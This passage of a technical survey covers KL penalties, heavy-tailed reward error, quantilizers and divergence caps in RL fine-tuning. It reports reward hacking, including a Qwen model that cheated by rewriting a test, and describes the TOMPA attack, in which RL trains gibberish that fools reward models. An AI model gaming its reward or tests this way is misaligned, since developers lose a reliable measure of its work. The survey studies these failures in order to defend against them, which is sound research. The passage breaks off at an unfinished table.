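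An update on one problem changes the network's answers to the others. If the same wrong answer is accepted on every problem, each update that rewards it makes it more likely on all of them. If it is accepted on only one, then whenever the network produces it on one of the other 63, the update makes it less likely. Before RL, 12.8 percent of accepted answers were wrong. After RL without a KL term, the average was 2.5 percent when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer and 16 percent when all the problems shared one.

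The ten runs behind the second average ranged from 2 to 56 percent, and half of them ended below the starting level. With a learning rate three times as high, however, the share of wrong answers rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer mattered.

This might explain the puzzle experiment, because rewriting the test works on every puzzle. Li and colleagues suggest this too but haven't measured it in a real language model. Their network gives only two-digit answers, and they planted the wrong answers in its training data, so the sizes of these effects probably don't carry over.

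A KL penalty pulls training back toward the base policy's proportions, whether those are good or bad. When each problem had its own wrong answer, raising λ to 0.3 undid an improvement, returning the share of wrong answers to its starting level and cutting accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a related result for noisy verifiers. Without a penalty, the share of bad responses goes to zero if the verifier is better than chance and to one if it is worse. With any positive penalty, the share settles between zero and one.

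Removing the KL penalty isn't safe either. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing expected reward pushes a policy toward a single outcome, and a KL penalty counteracts this only if developers tune it carefully. The Qwen model that almost always cheated by rewriting the test collapsed in this way. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that even if the penalty uses the reverse direction, KL(β‖π), one strategy gets nearly all the probability when its lead in reward is large enough compared with λ.

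### A behavior model that is too confident

In the cases so far, the base policy gave inhuman behavior too much probability. A learned model of behavior can also make the opposite error, putting nearly all its probability on a narrow range of actions in situations that the demonstrator never faced. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found this error in experiments with simulated robots, reported in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*.

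The actions in their tasks are continuous quantities, such as the forces on a robot's joints. Both policies are Gaussian, meaning that each gives a bell-shaped distribution of actions with a mean μ and a variance σ². Their divergence in a given situation is

KL(π‖β) = ln(σ_β/σ_π) + (σ_π² + (μ_π − μ_β)²)/(2σ_β²) − ½

Because σ_β² is in the denominator, any difference between the two means adds much more to the KL divergence when the base policy is confident. If the means differ by 0.5, the squared difference contributes 12.5 nats when σ_β² is 0.01 and 125 nats when it is 0.001. The training gradient also grows in proportion to 1/σ_β², so it can become large enough to make learning unstable.

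Researchers usually fit a behavior model by maximizing the probability of the demonstrated actions. This keeps the variance of its predictions realistic near the demonstrations but does not constrain it elsewhere. Rudner and colleagues found that a neural network's predictive variance fell toward zero away from the demonstrations, where it should have grown. The KL term then pulled the agent strongly toward actions that were little more than guesses.

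To isolate the effect, the experiment fixed the base policy's mean actions at a level that achieved 60 percent of the best possible performance, and changed only the policy's variance. As the variance shrank from 0.01 to 0.001, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and the agent's returns stalled or collapsed. At even smaller variances, the numbers became too large for the computer to represent.

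Standard ways of estimating a network's uncertainty didn't solve the problem. In one task, a simulated hand had to open a door after 25 demonstrations. Rudner and colleagues gave several base policies the same mean actions, and following those actions alone succeeded about 80 percent of the time. When the variances came from neural networks, including groups of networks trained separately, the agents succeeded at most 20 percent of the time and then got worse. These variances already had a minimum of about 0.01, so having a minimum variance wasn't enough to prevent the failure.

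The success rate was nearly 100 percent with a Gaussian process, which makes predictions by comparing a new situation with the stored demonstrations. Its variance grows as the situation becomes less like any of them, so the agent followed the expert closely in familiar situations and was free to explore in others. On a simulated running task, one demonstration worked as well as fifteen.

Rudner and colleagues wanted robots to learn faster, and more freedom in unfamiliar states helped with that. An overconfident base policy would be an unreliable safeguard, since it can hold an agent to a bad action as firmly as to a good one. But their fix loosens the KL constraint where nobody knows what the demonstrator would do, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem is about the freedom this gives the agent.

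## When errors in the reward have heavy tails

Even if the model of the teachers were perfect (β = τ), the reward would still contain errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if extreme scores are common enough under β, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from β. If true utility has no such extremes, those policies help students no more than the teachers did.

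### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability P(X > t) that a quantity X exceeds a high threshold t. A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential, which means that for every a > 0, however small,

e^(at) · P(X > t) → ∞ as t → ∞

Adult height has a light tail, and nobody has ever been twice the average height. Wealth has a heavy tail, and the richest people have more than a million times the median. If two strangers' heights add up to 4.2 meters, both are probably very tall, but if their fortunes add up to $100 billion, one of them probably has nearly all of it.

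As before, the proxy reward r is the true utility U plus the error e. If the error has a heavy tail and the utility has a light one, r also has a heavy tail, and a reply's enormous score is almost certainly due to an enormous error.

### Moving a little probability a long way

Let X be the proxy reward of a reply drawn from β, shifted so that its mean is zero. For any target c and a threshold t much larger than c, we can raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t by multiplying the probability of every reply above t by one factor and scaling all the others down by another.

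Replies scoring above t now occur a fraction c/t of the time, so they contribute more than c to the average. Allowing for their earlier contribution, the mean rises by at least c − t·P(X > t). If the original mean is finite, t·P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Within each of the two groups, the relative probabilities haven't changed, so the KL divergence depends only on how often a reply scores above t. It is at most

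(c/t) · ln( 1/P(X > t) )

If the tail is heavy, for any a > 0 the probability P(X > t) exceeds e^(−at) once t is large enough. The logarithm is then less than at, so the KL divergence is less than ac. Since a can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero as t grows, while the mean reward still rises by about c. This holds for any target c, which completes the proof.

Kwa and colleagues extend this result from a distribution of scores to a language model. The score depends only on the finished text, and for any distribution over texts, there is a token-by-token policy that produces it. Reweighting whole texts by their scores therefore gives a policy with the same total KL divergence as the reweighted score distribution.

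Take the Pareto tail P(X > t) = t⁻³ for t above 1, which has a mean of 1.5. With c = 10 and t = 10⁶, the probability of scoring above a million rises from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵. The divergence is 10⁻⁵·(ln 10¹³ − 1), or about 3 × 10⁻⁴ nats. Replies above the threshold score 1.5 million on average, so the mean reward rises by about 15. Higher thresholds give better bargains:

| Threshold t | Target c | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in mean reward |
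|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 15 |
| 10⁹ | 10 | 10⁻⁸ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 |
| 10⁹ | 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,500 |
| 10¹² | 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,500,000 |

The same trick fails with the exponential tail e^(−t). The logarithm equals t, so the divergence stays near c nats however high the threshold is, and a rise of 10 takes about 10 nats. With a normal distribution, the same rise requires more divergence as t grows, so extreme thresholds are inefficient.

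### What happens to true utility

The algebra behind the tilted policy also limits how far a light-tailed quantity can rise. For any policy π and any λ > 0,

E_π[U] ≤ λ·KL(π‖β) + λ·ln E_β[exp(U/λ)]

Suppose U has mean zero under β. If its tail is light, the last term is finite for large λ and shrinks to zero as λ grows, so a policy with a tiny KL divergence can gain only a tiny amount of U. When U is normal with standard deviation σ, the best choice of λ gives an upper bound of σ·√(2·KL) on the gain. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the same bound for any sub-Gaussian reward, roughly one with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

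At 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ nats, that limit is 0.024 standard deviations, so almost all of the 15-point rise in the first row is error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

"Catastrophic" here means a complete failure to improve, not necessarily a disaster. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier post that uses the term, compares it to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses a skill entirely but doesn't become worse than random at it. The policy in the first row gives ordinary replies 99,999 times in 100,000. Over a million conversations, it would give about ten other replies, while the unoptimized teacher would almost certainly give none of this kind. The theorem doesn't specify what these replies contain, so it doesn't establish whether they would do harm.

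True utility may also have a heavy tail, as an investment fund's profits do. A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the same result, expects error and utility both to have extremely heavy tails of a similar order. The post gives no guarantee for that case. If utility U and error e were independent and both had the t⁻³ tail, about half of the extra reward would be real utility, because half of the enormous scores would come from extremely good replies.

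### Light-tailed, independent error

Kwa and colleagues prove a more encouraging theorem for light tails. If error and utility are independent under β, both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit, then the true utility of the best penalized policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

The reason is that the tilting factor is a utility factor times an error factor. If U and e are independent, the error factor changes the distribution of errors but not the distribution of utility, so true utility has the same distribution as if the designers had optimized U itself with the same λ. This argument requires both factors to have finite averages at every λ, so the tails of U and e must be lighter than any exponential, as a normal distribution's are.

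Much of the divergence still goes toward raising the error instead of utility. Suppose utility U and the error are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. With λ = 0.5, the proxy reward rises by 10 points at a KL divergence of 10 nats, but only 2 of those points are utility and the other 8 are error. Optimizing U directly with the same 10 nats would have raised U by 4.5 points.

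Similar results hold if the optimizer keeps only replies that score above a threshold t. With independent, light-tailed error of this kind, the average utility of the selected replies grows without limit as t rises, but with a sufficiently heavy error tail and a much lighter utility tail, the average returns to that of the base policy. A reply with one more point of utility needs one point less error to reach the threshold. If the error is normal with standard deviation 1, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so the extra point greatly improves the reply's chance of being selected. If the error has the t⁻³ tail, an error above 999 is only 0.3 percent more likely than one above 1,000, so the extra point makes little difference.

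Kwa and colleagues tested this on simulated data using best-of-N selection, which draws N samples from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With normal errors, true utility kept rising up to N = 65,536. With lognormal or Student t errors, which have heavy tails, true utility rose and then fell. The fall began at an N of around 100 to 1,000 in five of the six combinations tested. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, true utility never improved noticeably.

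Mroueh proves that, under mild conditions, best-of-N has a KL divergence of at most ln N − (N−1)/N. So the decline in those five cases began at no more than about 3.6 to 5.9 nats, well below the budgets of 10 and 20 nats in Cohen and colleagues' experiments.

### When error depends on utility

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues concede that it seems to fail in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates flattery makes its largest errors on flattering replies, and flattery also affects how useful a reply is.

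One might hope that an unbiased error would be enough. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which U follows a standard normal distribution. When U lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4, and otherwise it is exactly zero. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. But very high scores now come almost entirely from mediocre replies, since only they can have large errors. As the threshold rises, the average utility of the selected replies approaches 1 and stops there. (The footnote puts the limit at 0, but within the mediocre range selection still favors the top.)

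Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two kinds of dependence in more detail. In one, utility and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among replies whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold m, the average utility is approximately

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

They assume that utility varies more than error, which makes the fraction always positive. The correlation between proxy and utility among the selected replies still approaches zero, but they call the case benign because utility keeps growing.

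The same formula gives a worse result when the error varies more. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the reward tends to underrate useful replies. The fraction is then −0.25, so each extra point of proxy reward lowers utility by a quarter of a point. A KL-penalized policy 10 nats from β would be about 1.6 standard deviations worse than β, even though every tail is as light as a normal distribution's.

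In the other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where utility is lowest. Selecting for a high proxy reward then drives true utility to its minimum. In one version, where utility averages 1 and can't fall below 0, replies that score above 100 have an average utility of about 0.0001. A lighter error tail makes the decline faster in this example, which shows how much the outcome depends on the relationship between error and utility. The failure is worse than in the independent case, where utility returns to the base policy's average.

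### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B, a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

They plotted the scores against the values expected from normal and exponential distributions. A heavy tail would bend away from a straight line on these plots. They also used the Hill estimator, which measures how far the top scores exceed a threshold on a logarithmic scale and stabilizes if the tail follows a power law. The small model's scores on random tokens looked normal. Starling's scores on Llama's text also looked roughly normal, and the Hill estimator didn't stabilize. Only Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, because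 their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's but could still be light.

A light-tailed total is good evidence that the error is light-tailed too, because a heavy-tailed error would show up in the total unless an equally heavy-tailed utility cancelled it. But 16,000 samples provide little evidence about replies rarer than one in 16,000, such as those in the worked example, which had a probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

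Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring text directly. Their algorithm, Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, repeatedly swaps tokens in a sequence to raise its reward. After 1,000 rounds, the best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's own text. Its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.7, or about ten nats of surprise per token. A policy that wrote this sequence 1 percent of the time and otherwise copied Llama would have a KL divergence of

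0.01 × (1,339.7 − 4.6) = 13.35 nats

and would gain only 0.026 points of reward. The same 13.35 nats would be enough to give only replies from Llama's top-scoring one in 628,000.

When a policy occasionally uses a rare text, the reward it gains per nat is roughly the text's extra score divided by its surprise, ln(1/β(x)). Catastrophic Goodhart requires texts for which this ratio keeps growing. In this calculation, the ratio was about 0.002 points per nat. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues don't rule out that a stronger search would find something worse.

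### Nonsense that earns high scores

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) has since used a stronger search to find nonsense with much higher scores. In its Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA), a language model writes a response, and a fixed rule turns it into gibberish by replacing each token with another. The reward model scores the gibberish, and RL trains the language model to raise that score. The attack requires only the scores, not access to the reward model's internal workings.

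Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. They used two replacement rules. One treats a Qwen model's token IDs as Llama token IDs, and the other randomly shuffles Llama's vocabulary.

| Text | Mean score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
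| TOMPA, Qwen tokens read as Llama's | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% |

One response to a prompt for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog repeated strings such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule". It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. A second reward model, built on Qwen, also scored the attacks higher than most of GPT-5's answers.

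These results make the test on 30,000 random sequences less reassuring. Random tokens scored badly, so such a test could easily have missed the problem. The shuffled text averaged −18.15 before training, and the patterns that the reward model scores too highly emerged only through RL.

These results don't establish a heavy tail, however. A heavy tail would require scores to keep climbing as texts get rarer, but the scores from the shuffled-vocabulary attacks cluster tightly. Across eight attempts at a prompt, the lowest score averaged 42.8 and the highest 44.5. The attack also ran with no KL penalty, and Zhang, Huo and colleagues don't report how probable the gibberish would be under an ordinary language model.

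That probability determines how much a KL term would help. Suppose the gibberish had one nat of surprise per token over its 2,048 tokens. A budget of 20 nats would then let a policy write it about 1 percent of the time, for a gain of roughly 0.3 points over GPT-5's average. A penalty is less dependable than a budget. With λ at 0.05, an advantage of 26.3 points offsets the penalty on 526 nats, so a policy would write the gibberish all the time if its surprise averaged less than about 0.26 nats per token. The average might be that low, because the responses are repetitive and language models readily predict more of a repeated pattern, as they did with the silent teacher. But in the attack that used Qwen's tokens, the first 1,792 tokens alone scored below GPT-5's average, and the high score appeared only at nearly full length, so a policy would have to write most of the unlikely text before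 it gained any advantage.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller version of the attack with a KL penalty. The target reward model's score kept rising as the policy moved away from its reference, while a second reward model's score rose and then fell. This is weak evidence about closeness to human behavior, because the penalty applied to the attacker's tokens before they were replaced. The replacement turned even the reference policy's output into gibberish before either reward model scored it.

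### Bounded and clipped rewards

A language model with a maximum response length can write only finitely many texts, so its reward always has a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues reply that a reward is effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well up to its maximum. That maximum can be very high because, as Mroueh points out, typical reward models end in a layer that outputs a single number with no built-in limit. Reward models also learn from comparisons between pairs of responses. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026), this training captures which response people prefer but not by how much, so the error in the reward can grow without limit even if the training loss is perfect.

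A single outlier can spoil a bounded reward. Suppose ordinary replies score evenly between 0 and 1, and a glitch reply with a base probability of one in a million scores 1,000. To keep the glitch down to half of all replies, λ must be about 72. At that value, the average score of the ordinary replies rises only from 0.5 to 0.501. No value of λ makes the ordinary replies much better without making the glitch almost certain. Best-of-100 selection would raise the ordinary average to 0.99 and pick the glitch only once in 10,000 tries, because it uses only the order of the scores, not their size.

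Clipping every score at 1 would also solve this problem. At λ = 0.1, the glitch would then make up about one reply in 100,000. Clipping is easy and sensible when large rewards are always mistakes. Researchers who train agents on Atari games have long clipped each change in score to between −1 and 1.

In other cases, large values carry real information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits are heavy-tailed. If the developers clip those profits in the reward, the agent has no incentive to account for the size of huge gains or losses. A teaching assistant's reward can have the same problem with very bad outcomes. If the lowest possible score is −1, a dull lesson and a lesson that persuades a student to hurt themselves may both receive it.

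The developers must also bound each individual score. If they only apply a bounded function to the *average* reward, a policy can still use rare, enormous errors in the reward to raise the average to where the function is nearly flat. The policy then does best by reducing its KL divergence almost to zero, which also removes nearly all the gain in utility.

### Whether training finds these policies

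The theorem proves that bad policies exist close to β, but not that training would find them. When the reward is heavy-tailed, the usual KL-penalized objective has no maximum because some other policy always scores higher, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence than settle on the theorem's policies, whose divergence is near zero. That might allow true utility to increase as well.

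They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary replies, how often it exploits an error, and how large that error is. To exploit larger errors within the budget, it must exploit them less often or give up some quality. Once errors supply most of the reward, giving up quality loses very little reward, while exploiting errors less often loses a lot. They therefore expect true utility to end up near the base policy's level, though this argument is not a theorem.

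Training would almost certainly never sample an isolated glitch with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, but it can more easily find an error that grows in small steps. Kwa and colleagues built such an error into an experiment with Pythia 1B. They treated a reward model's score as the true utility and added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training program adjusted the KL penalty toward a target of 0.5. The model first wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than normal, and later wrote text crammed with the word as the proxy reward passed a billion.

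This confirms that RL can optimize for a heavy-tailed error in the reward despite a KL term. The trained policy differs somewhat from the theorem's, which would write normally almost all the time. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the training settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues made an ordinary reward heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. This never changes which of two responses scores higher. With a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from its reference, but the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. They recommend a Rényi divergence instead of KL. Part of the effect may come from scale. The eighth power turns a score of 3 into 6,561 while the penalty's weight, λ, stays at 1, so the penalty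 becomes far weaker relative to the reward for high-scoring responses.

### Overoptimization with light tails

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models on learned reward models and measured the results with a separate "gold" reward. As the KL divergence grew, the gold reward rose and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimization. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes similar declines in a wide range of RL environments and gives a geometric explanation. If reward models have light tails, catastrophic Goodhart can't be the cause of the decline in language models. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is dependence between error and utility.

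An identity from Monteiro Paes and colleagues shows how this can happen. For the tilted policy π*,

E_π*[U] − E_β[U] = Cov_β( U, exp(r/λ)/Z )

The covariance is over replies from the base policy, and the second quantity is the factor by which training multiplies each reply's probability. When λ is large, that factor is roughly linear in r, so the gain depends on whether reward and utility agree across ordinary replies. When λ is small, only the highest-scoring replies have much weight. Even without a heavy tail, a reward can agree with utility across ordinary replies and disagree among the highest-scoring ones.

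Suppose the base policy gives a plain lesson 70 percent of the time, with a reward and utility of 0.4 each. It gives a warm, clear lesson 29.9 percent of the time, with a reward of 0.7 and a utility of 0.8. The remaining 0.1 percent of the time, it gives empty flattery, with a reward of 0.9 and a utility of 0.

| λ | KL divergence (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
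| No optimization | 0 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 0.03 | 4.7 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| 0.02 | 6.8 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Every reward here is between 0 and 1. Mild optimization mostly replaces plain lessons with warm ones, and stronger optimization replaces warm lessons with flattery.

For bounded rewards, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss of true utility from using the proxy is at most a constant times the typical size of the error under β. But in the worst case that constant is exp(2R/λ)/λ, where R is the largest reward. With R = 1 and λ = 0.05, it is about 5 × 10¹⁸, so the bound is uninformative even when the typical error is very small.

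They also examine the common practice of averaging several reward models. If the models' errors are unbiased and independent of each other, the resulting policy's true utility approaches the ideal at a rate of 1/√n for n models. Errors that the models share don't average out, and models fine-tuned from the same base model may well share errors. If all of them score flattery too highly, averaging them doesn't change the results in the table above.

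The proxy score rises in every row, so a developer who sees only that column has no reason to stop optimizing. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on how far developers optimize it. Developers can detect a decline after it begins by having people judge samples at each stage of training, as long as the flattery that fools the classifier doesn't also fool the judges.

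## Divergences and ratio caps that control rare events better

A KL limit protects poorly against rare threats and rare errors in the reward because it averages the logarithm of the density ratio π(x)/β(x), and this logarithm stays fairly small even when the ratio is very large. Several researchers therefore recommend measures that penalize large ratios more steeply or forbid them.

### Giving large ratios more weight

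The χ² divergence averages the ratio itself over what π does, then subtracts one:

χ²(π‖β) = E_π[ π(x)/β(x) ] − 1

The Rényi divergence of order a, for a above 1, raises the ratio to a power before averaging and takes a logarithm afterwards, so that the result is in nats:

D_a(π‖β) = (1/(a−1)) · ln E_π[ (π(x)/β(x))^(a−1) ]

The Rényi divergence of order 2 is ln(1 + χ²). As the order a falls to 1, the Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence, and as a grows to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest value of π(x)/β(x). It never decreases as a rises, so a limit of 10 nats is at least as strict at a higher order. A density-ratio cap, which requires π(x) ≤ C·β(x) for every x, is equivalent to a limit of ln C at infinite order.

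In the first chat example, training raised the probability of praise from 1 to 50 percent, at a KL divergence of 1.61 nats. The χ² divergence for that change is 24.3, so the order-2 divergence is 3.23 nats. The largest probability ratio is 50, and its logarithm is 3.91 nats.

The data-processing inequality holds for Rényi divergences too, so we can bound the probability of a threat much as before. Let q be its probability under β and p its probability under π, and suppose that D_a(π‖β) ≤ D. Keeping only a note of whether a threat occurred gives

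p^a·q^(1−a) + (1−p)^a·(1−q)^(1−a) ≤ e^((a−1)D)

The second term on the left is never negative. Dropping it and solving for p leaves

p ≤ (q·e^D)^((a−1)/a)

For a ratio cap, the exponent is 1 and the bound is C times q. The table applies these bounds to a one-in-a-billion threat, with the exact KL figures from earlier for comparison.

| Limit (nats) | KL | Order 2 | Order 4 | Ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
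| 1 | 0.059 | 0.00005 | 0.0000004 | 0.000000003 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.0047 | 0.0003 | 0.00002 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The choice of measure matters a great deal when the limit is 10 nats but hardly matters at 20, because 20 is close to the 20.7 nats that make a one-in-a-billion event certain. Making the event certain takes 20.7 nats at every order, because the density ratio is then the same for every conversation with a threat.

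Making misbehavior rare lowers KL divergence much more than it lowers the other measures. A policy that makes a threat in 1 percent of conversations has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, but its Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 nats, and a cap on the log probability ratio would have to be at least 16.1 nats to allow it.

This changes which policy is best. In the earlier example, a teacher could correct a mistake plainly, encourage the student or threaten the student. Under a weak KL penalty, the best policy made threats about half the time and had a KL divergence of 10.3 nats. If the order-2 divergence is limited to 10.3 nats instead, the best policy threatens the student in about one lesson in 180 and encourages the student in nearly all the others.

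### Choosing from the top of the base policy

Under a ratio cap of C, the policy with the highest expected reward chooses randomly from the best 1/C of β's behavior, ranked by reward. It multiplies β's probabilities by C, starting with the highest-reward behavior and moving down the ranking until the new probabilities add up to one.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named such a policy a quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. If it samples from the top fraction f of the base policy's actions, the largest density ratio is 1/f. For any cost c(x) that is never negative, it follows that

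E_π[c(x)] ≤ (1/f)·E_β[c(x)]

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent has at most ten times the expected harm of the base policy, and one that picks from the top 1 percent has at most a hundred times. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also addressed the worry that an agent aiming only for a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people rarely would.

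A quantilizer's guarantee is useful when harmful actions are much rarer than f. *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction on LessWrong, calls the chance of extreme behavior minuscule because mild actions greatly outnumber extreme ones, but that ratio alone isn't enough. If one action in a hundred is extreme and the extreme ones all score highest, a quantilizer with f = 0.01 always takes an extreme action.

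Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows when a quantilizer also protects average utility. True utility is U = r + h, where r is the reward and h is everything the reward leaves out. If h is never positive and averages at least −k under the demonstrations, the quantilizer's expected utility is at least its expected reward minus k/f, and no other policy has a better guarantee. This is because an adversary who knew the policy could place all the hidden harm on the action with the largest density ratio, and the quantilizer has the lowest maximum ratio of any policy with the same expected reward.

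The guarantee weakens if h can be positive, because hidden benefits can then offset hidden costs in the average. Suppose h can be as high as 1 and averages zero. The top tenth of the actions could then all have an h of −9 while the rest have an h of 1. If h has no upper limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee. Lessons can easily do a student unmeasured good as well as harm, so h can probably be positive for a teaching assistant. This doesn't affect the guarantee for the probability of a threat, because a threat either happens or doesn't, so its cost is never negative.

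Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks whose rewards an optimizer could game. The quantilizers learned to imitate the top-scoring fraction of recorded human play. They achieved more true reward than ordinary RL agents on all three tasks, but less than plain imitation on two, including a pinball game, the only task where the theory gives a guarantee. The top 1 percent of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about four games, which may be too few to imitate well.

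A related guarantee covers rewards that are wrong in some states. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. If one state in 10,000 has a corrupt reward, the recommended threshold is 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. As long as at least 1 percent of states exceed it, at most 1 percent of the states the agent picks from are corrupt. A maximizer would choose the corrupt state if its observed reward were the highest.

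Best-of-n selection has a built-in ratio cap of n. It can return a reply x only if at least one of its n samples is x, which happens with probability at most n·β(x). With 100 samples, a threat that has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each sample has less than a one-in-10-million chance of being returned, however much the reward model overrates it. The order-2 divergence is then at most 3.9 nats, according to a formula derived by Zhang, Li and colleagues. Reaching a ratio of e¹⁰ would take 22,026 samples per reply, so computing costs alone keep developers to low ratios. But true utility can still fall at low ratios, as it did in simulations by Kwa and colleagues.

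### Caps multiply

A cap limits the ratio only for the unit it applies to. Best-of-4 selection on each reply caps the ratio at 4 per reply, but over 15 replies the ratio for the whole conversation can reach 4¹⁵ = 2³⁰, or about a billion. A whole-conversation cap of e¹⁰, spread evenly over 200 tokens, allows a factor of only about 1.05 per token.

Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a later post, extends the idea to repeated decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy. The extension amounts to assuming that the harm in each round is independent of the harm in other rounds, which is a strong assumption for a policy that keeps misbehaving once it starts.

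Many RL programs already clip a density ratio, but this doesn't cap the policy's ratio to β. To keep each update stable, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, clips the ratio between the new policy and the version just before the update. Hundreds of small updates can still multiply into an enormous change.

### Comparing the situations a policy reaches

Small changes in action can also add up through their effect on the world. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated diabetes patient. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin, so the optimized policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. Each dose looks ordinary, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

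They recommend comparing occupancy measures instead, which measure how often each policy visits each combination of state and action, with later steps discounted. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with true utility over the states and actions that the base policy visits. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, but it stops being one when autonomous cars learn to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic flows freely.

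Let ρ be that correlation, and let σ_r and σ_U be the standard deviations of reward and utility under β. Writing Δ for the change in an average when π replaces β, their theorem is

ΔU/σ_U ≥ (1/ρ) · ( Δr/σ_r − √((1−ρ²)·χ²) )

where χ² compares the two occupancy measures. To see why, put reward and utility in standard units and split the reward into ρ times the utility and √(1−ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. Training may raise the remainder. But the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that a change of policy can shift the average of any quantity with a standard deviation of 1 by at most √χ². Subtracting the most that the remainder could have contributed leaves the least that utility must have contributed.

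With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, the remainder can account for at most 0.6 standard deviations of extra reward. Any extra reward above that limit proves that true utility has risen. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy exceeds the limit, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such a guarantee is hard to obtain in general. They also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions alone can give a lower bound of this kind. But the total KL over an episode (as opposed to the average per step) still limits how far the visited states can shift, because the states are part of the episode.

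The correlation between reward and utility is hard to measure when harms are rare. Suppose the reward matches utility exactly in ordinary lessons, where both have a standard deviation of 1, and a one-in-a-billion threat has a utility of minus one million. The threat raises the standard deviation of utility to about 32 and lowers the true correlation to about 0.03. A developer who checks a million lessons will almost certainly see no threats and measure a correlation of 1. The recommended penalty is proportional to √(1−ρ²), where ρ is the correlation, so the developer would apply no penalty.

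The experiments covered four simulated environments and a chat model. For the chat model, a larger reward model stood in for true utility. For each method, the table shows the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
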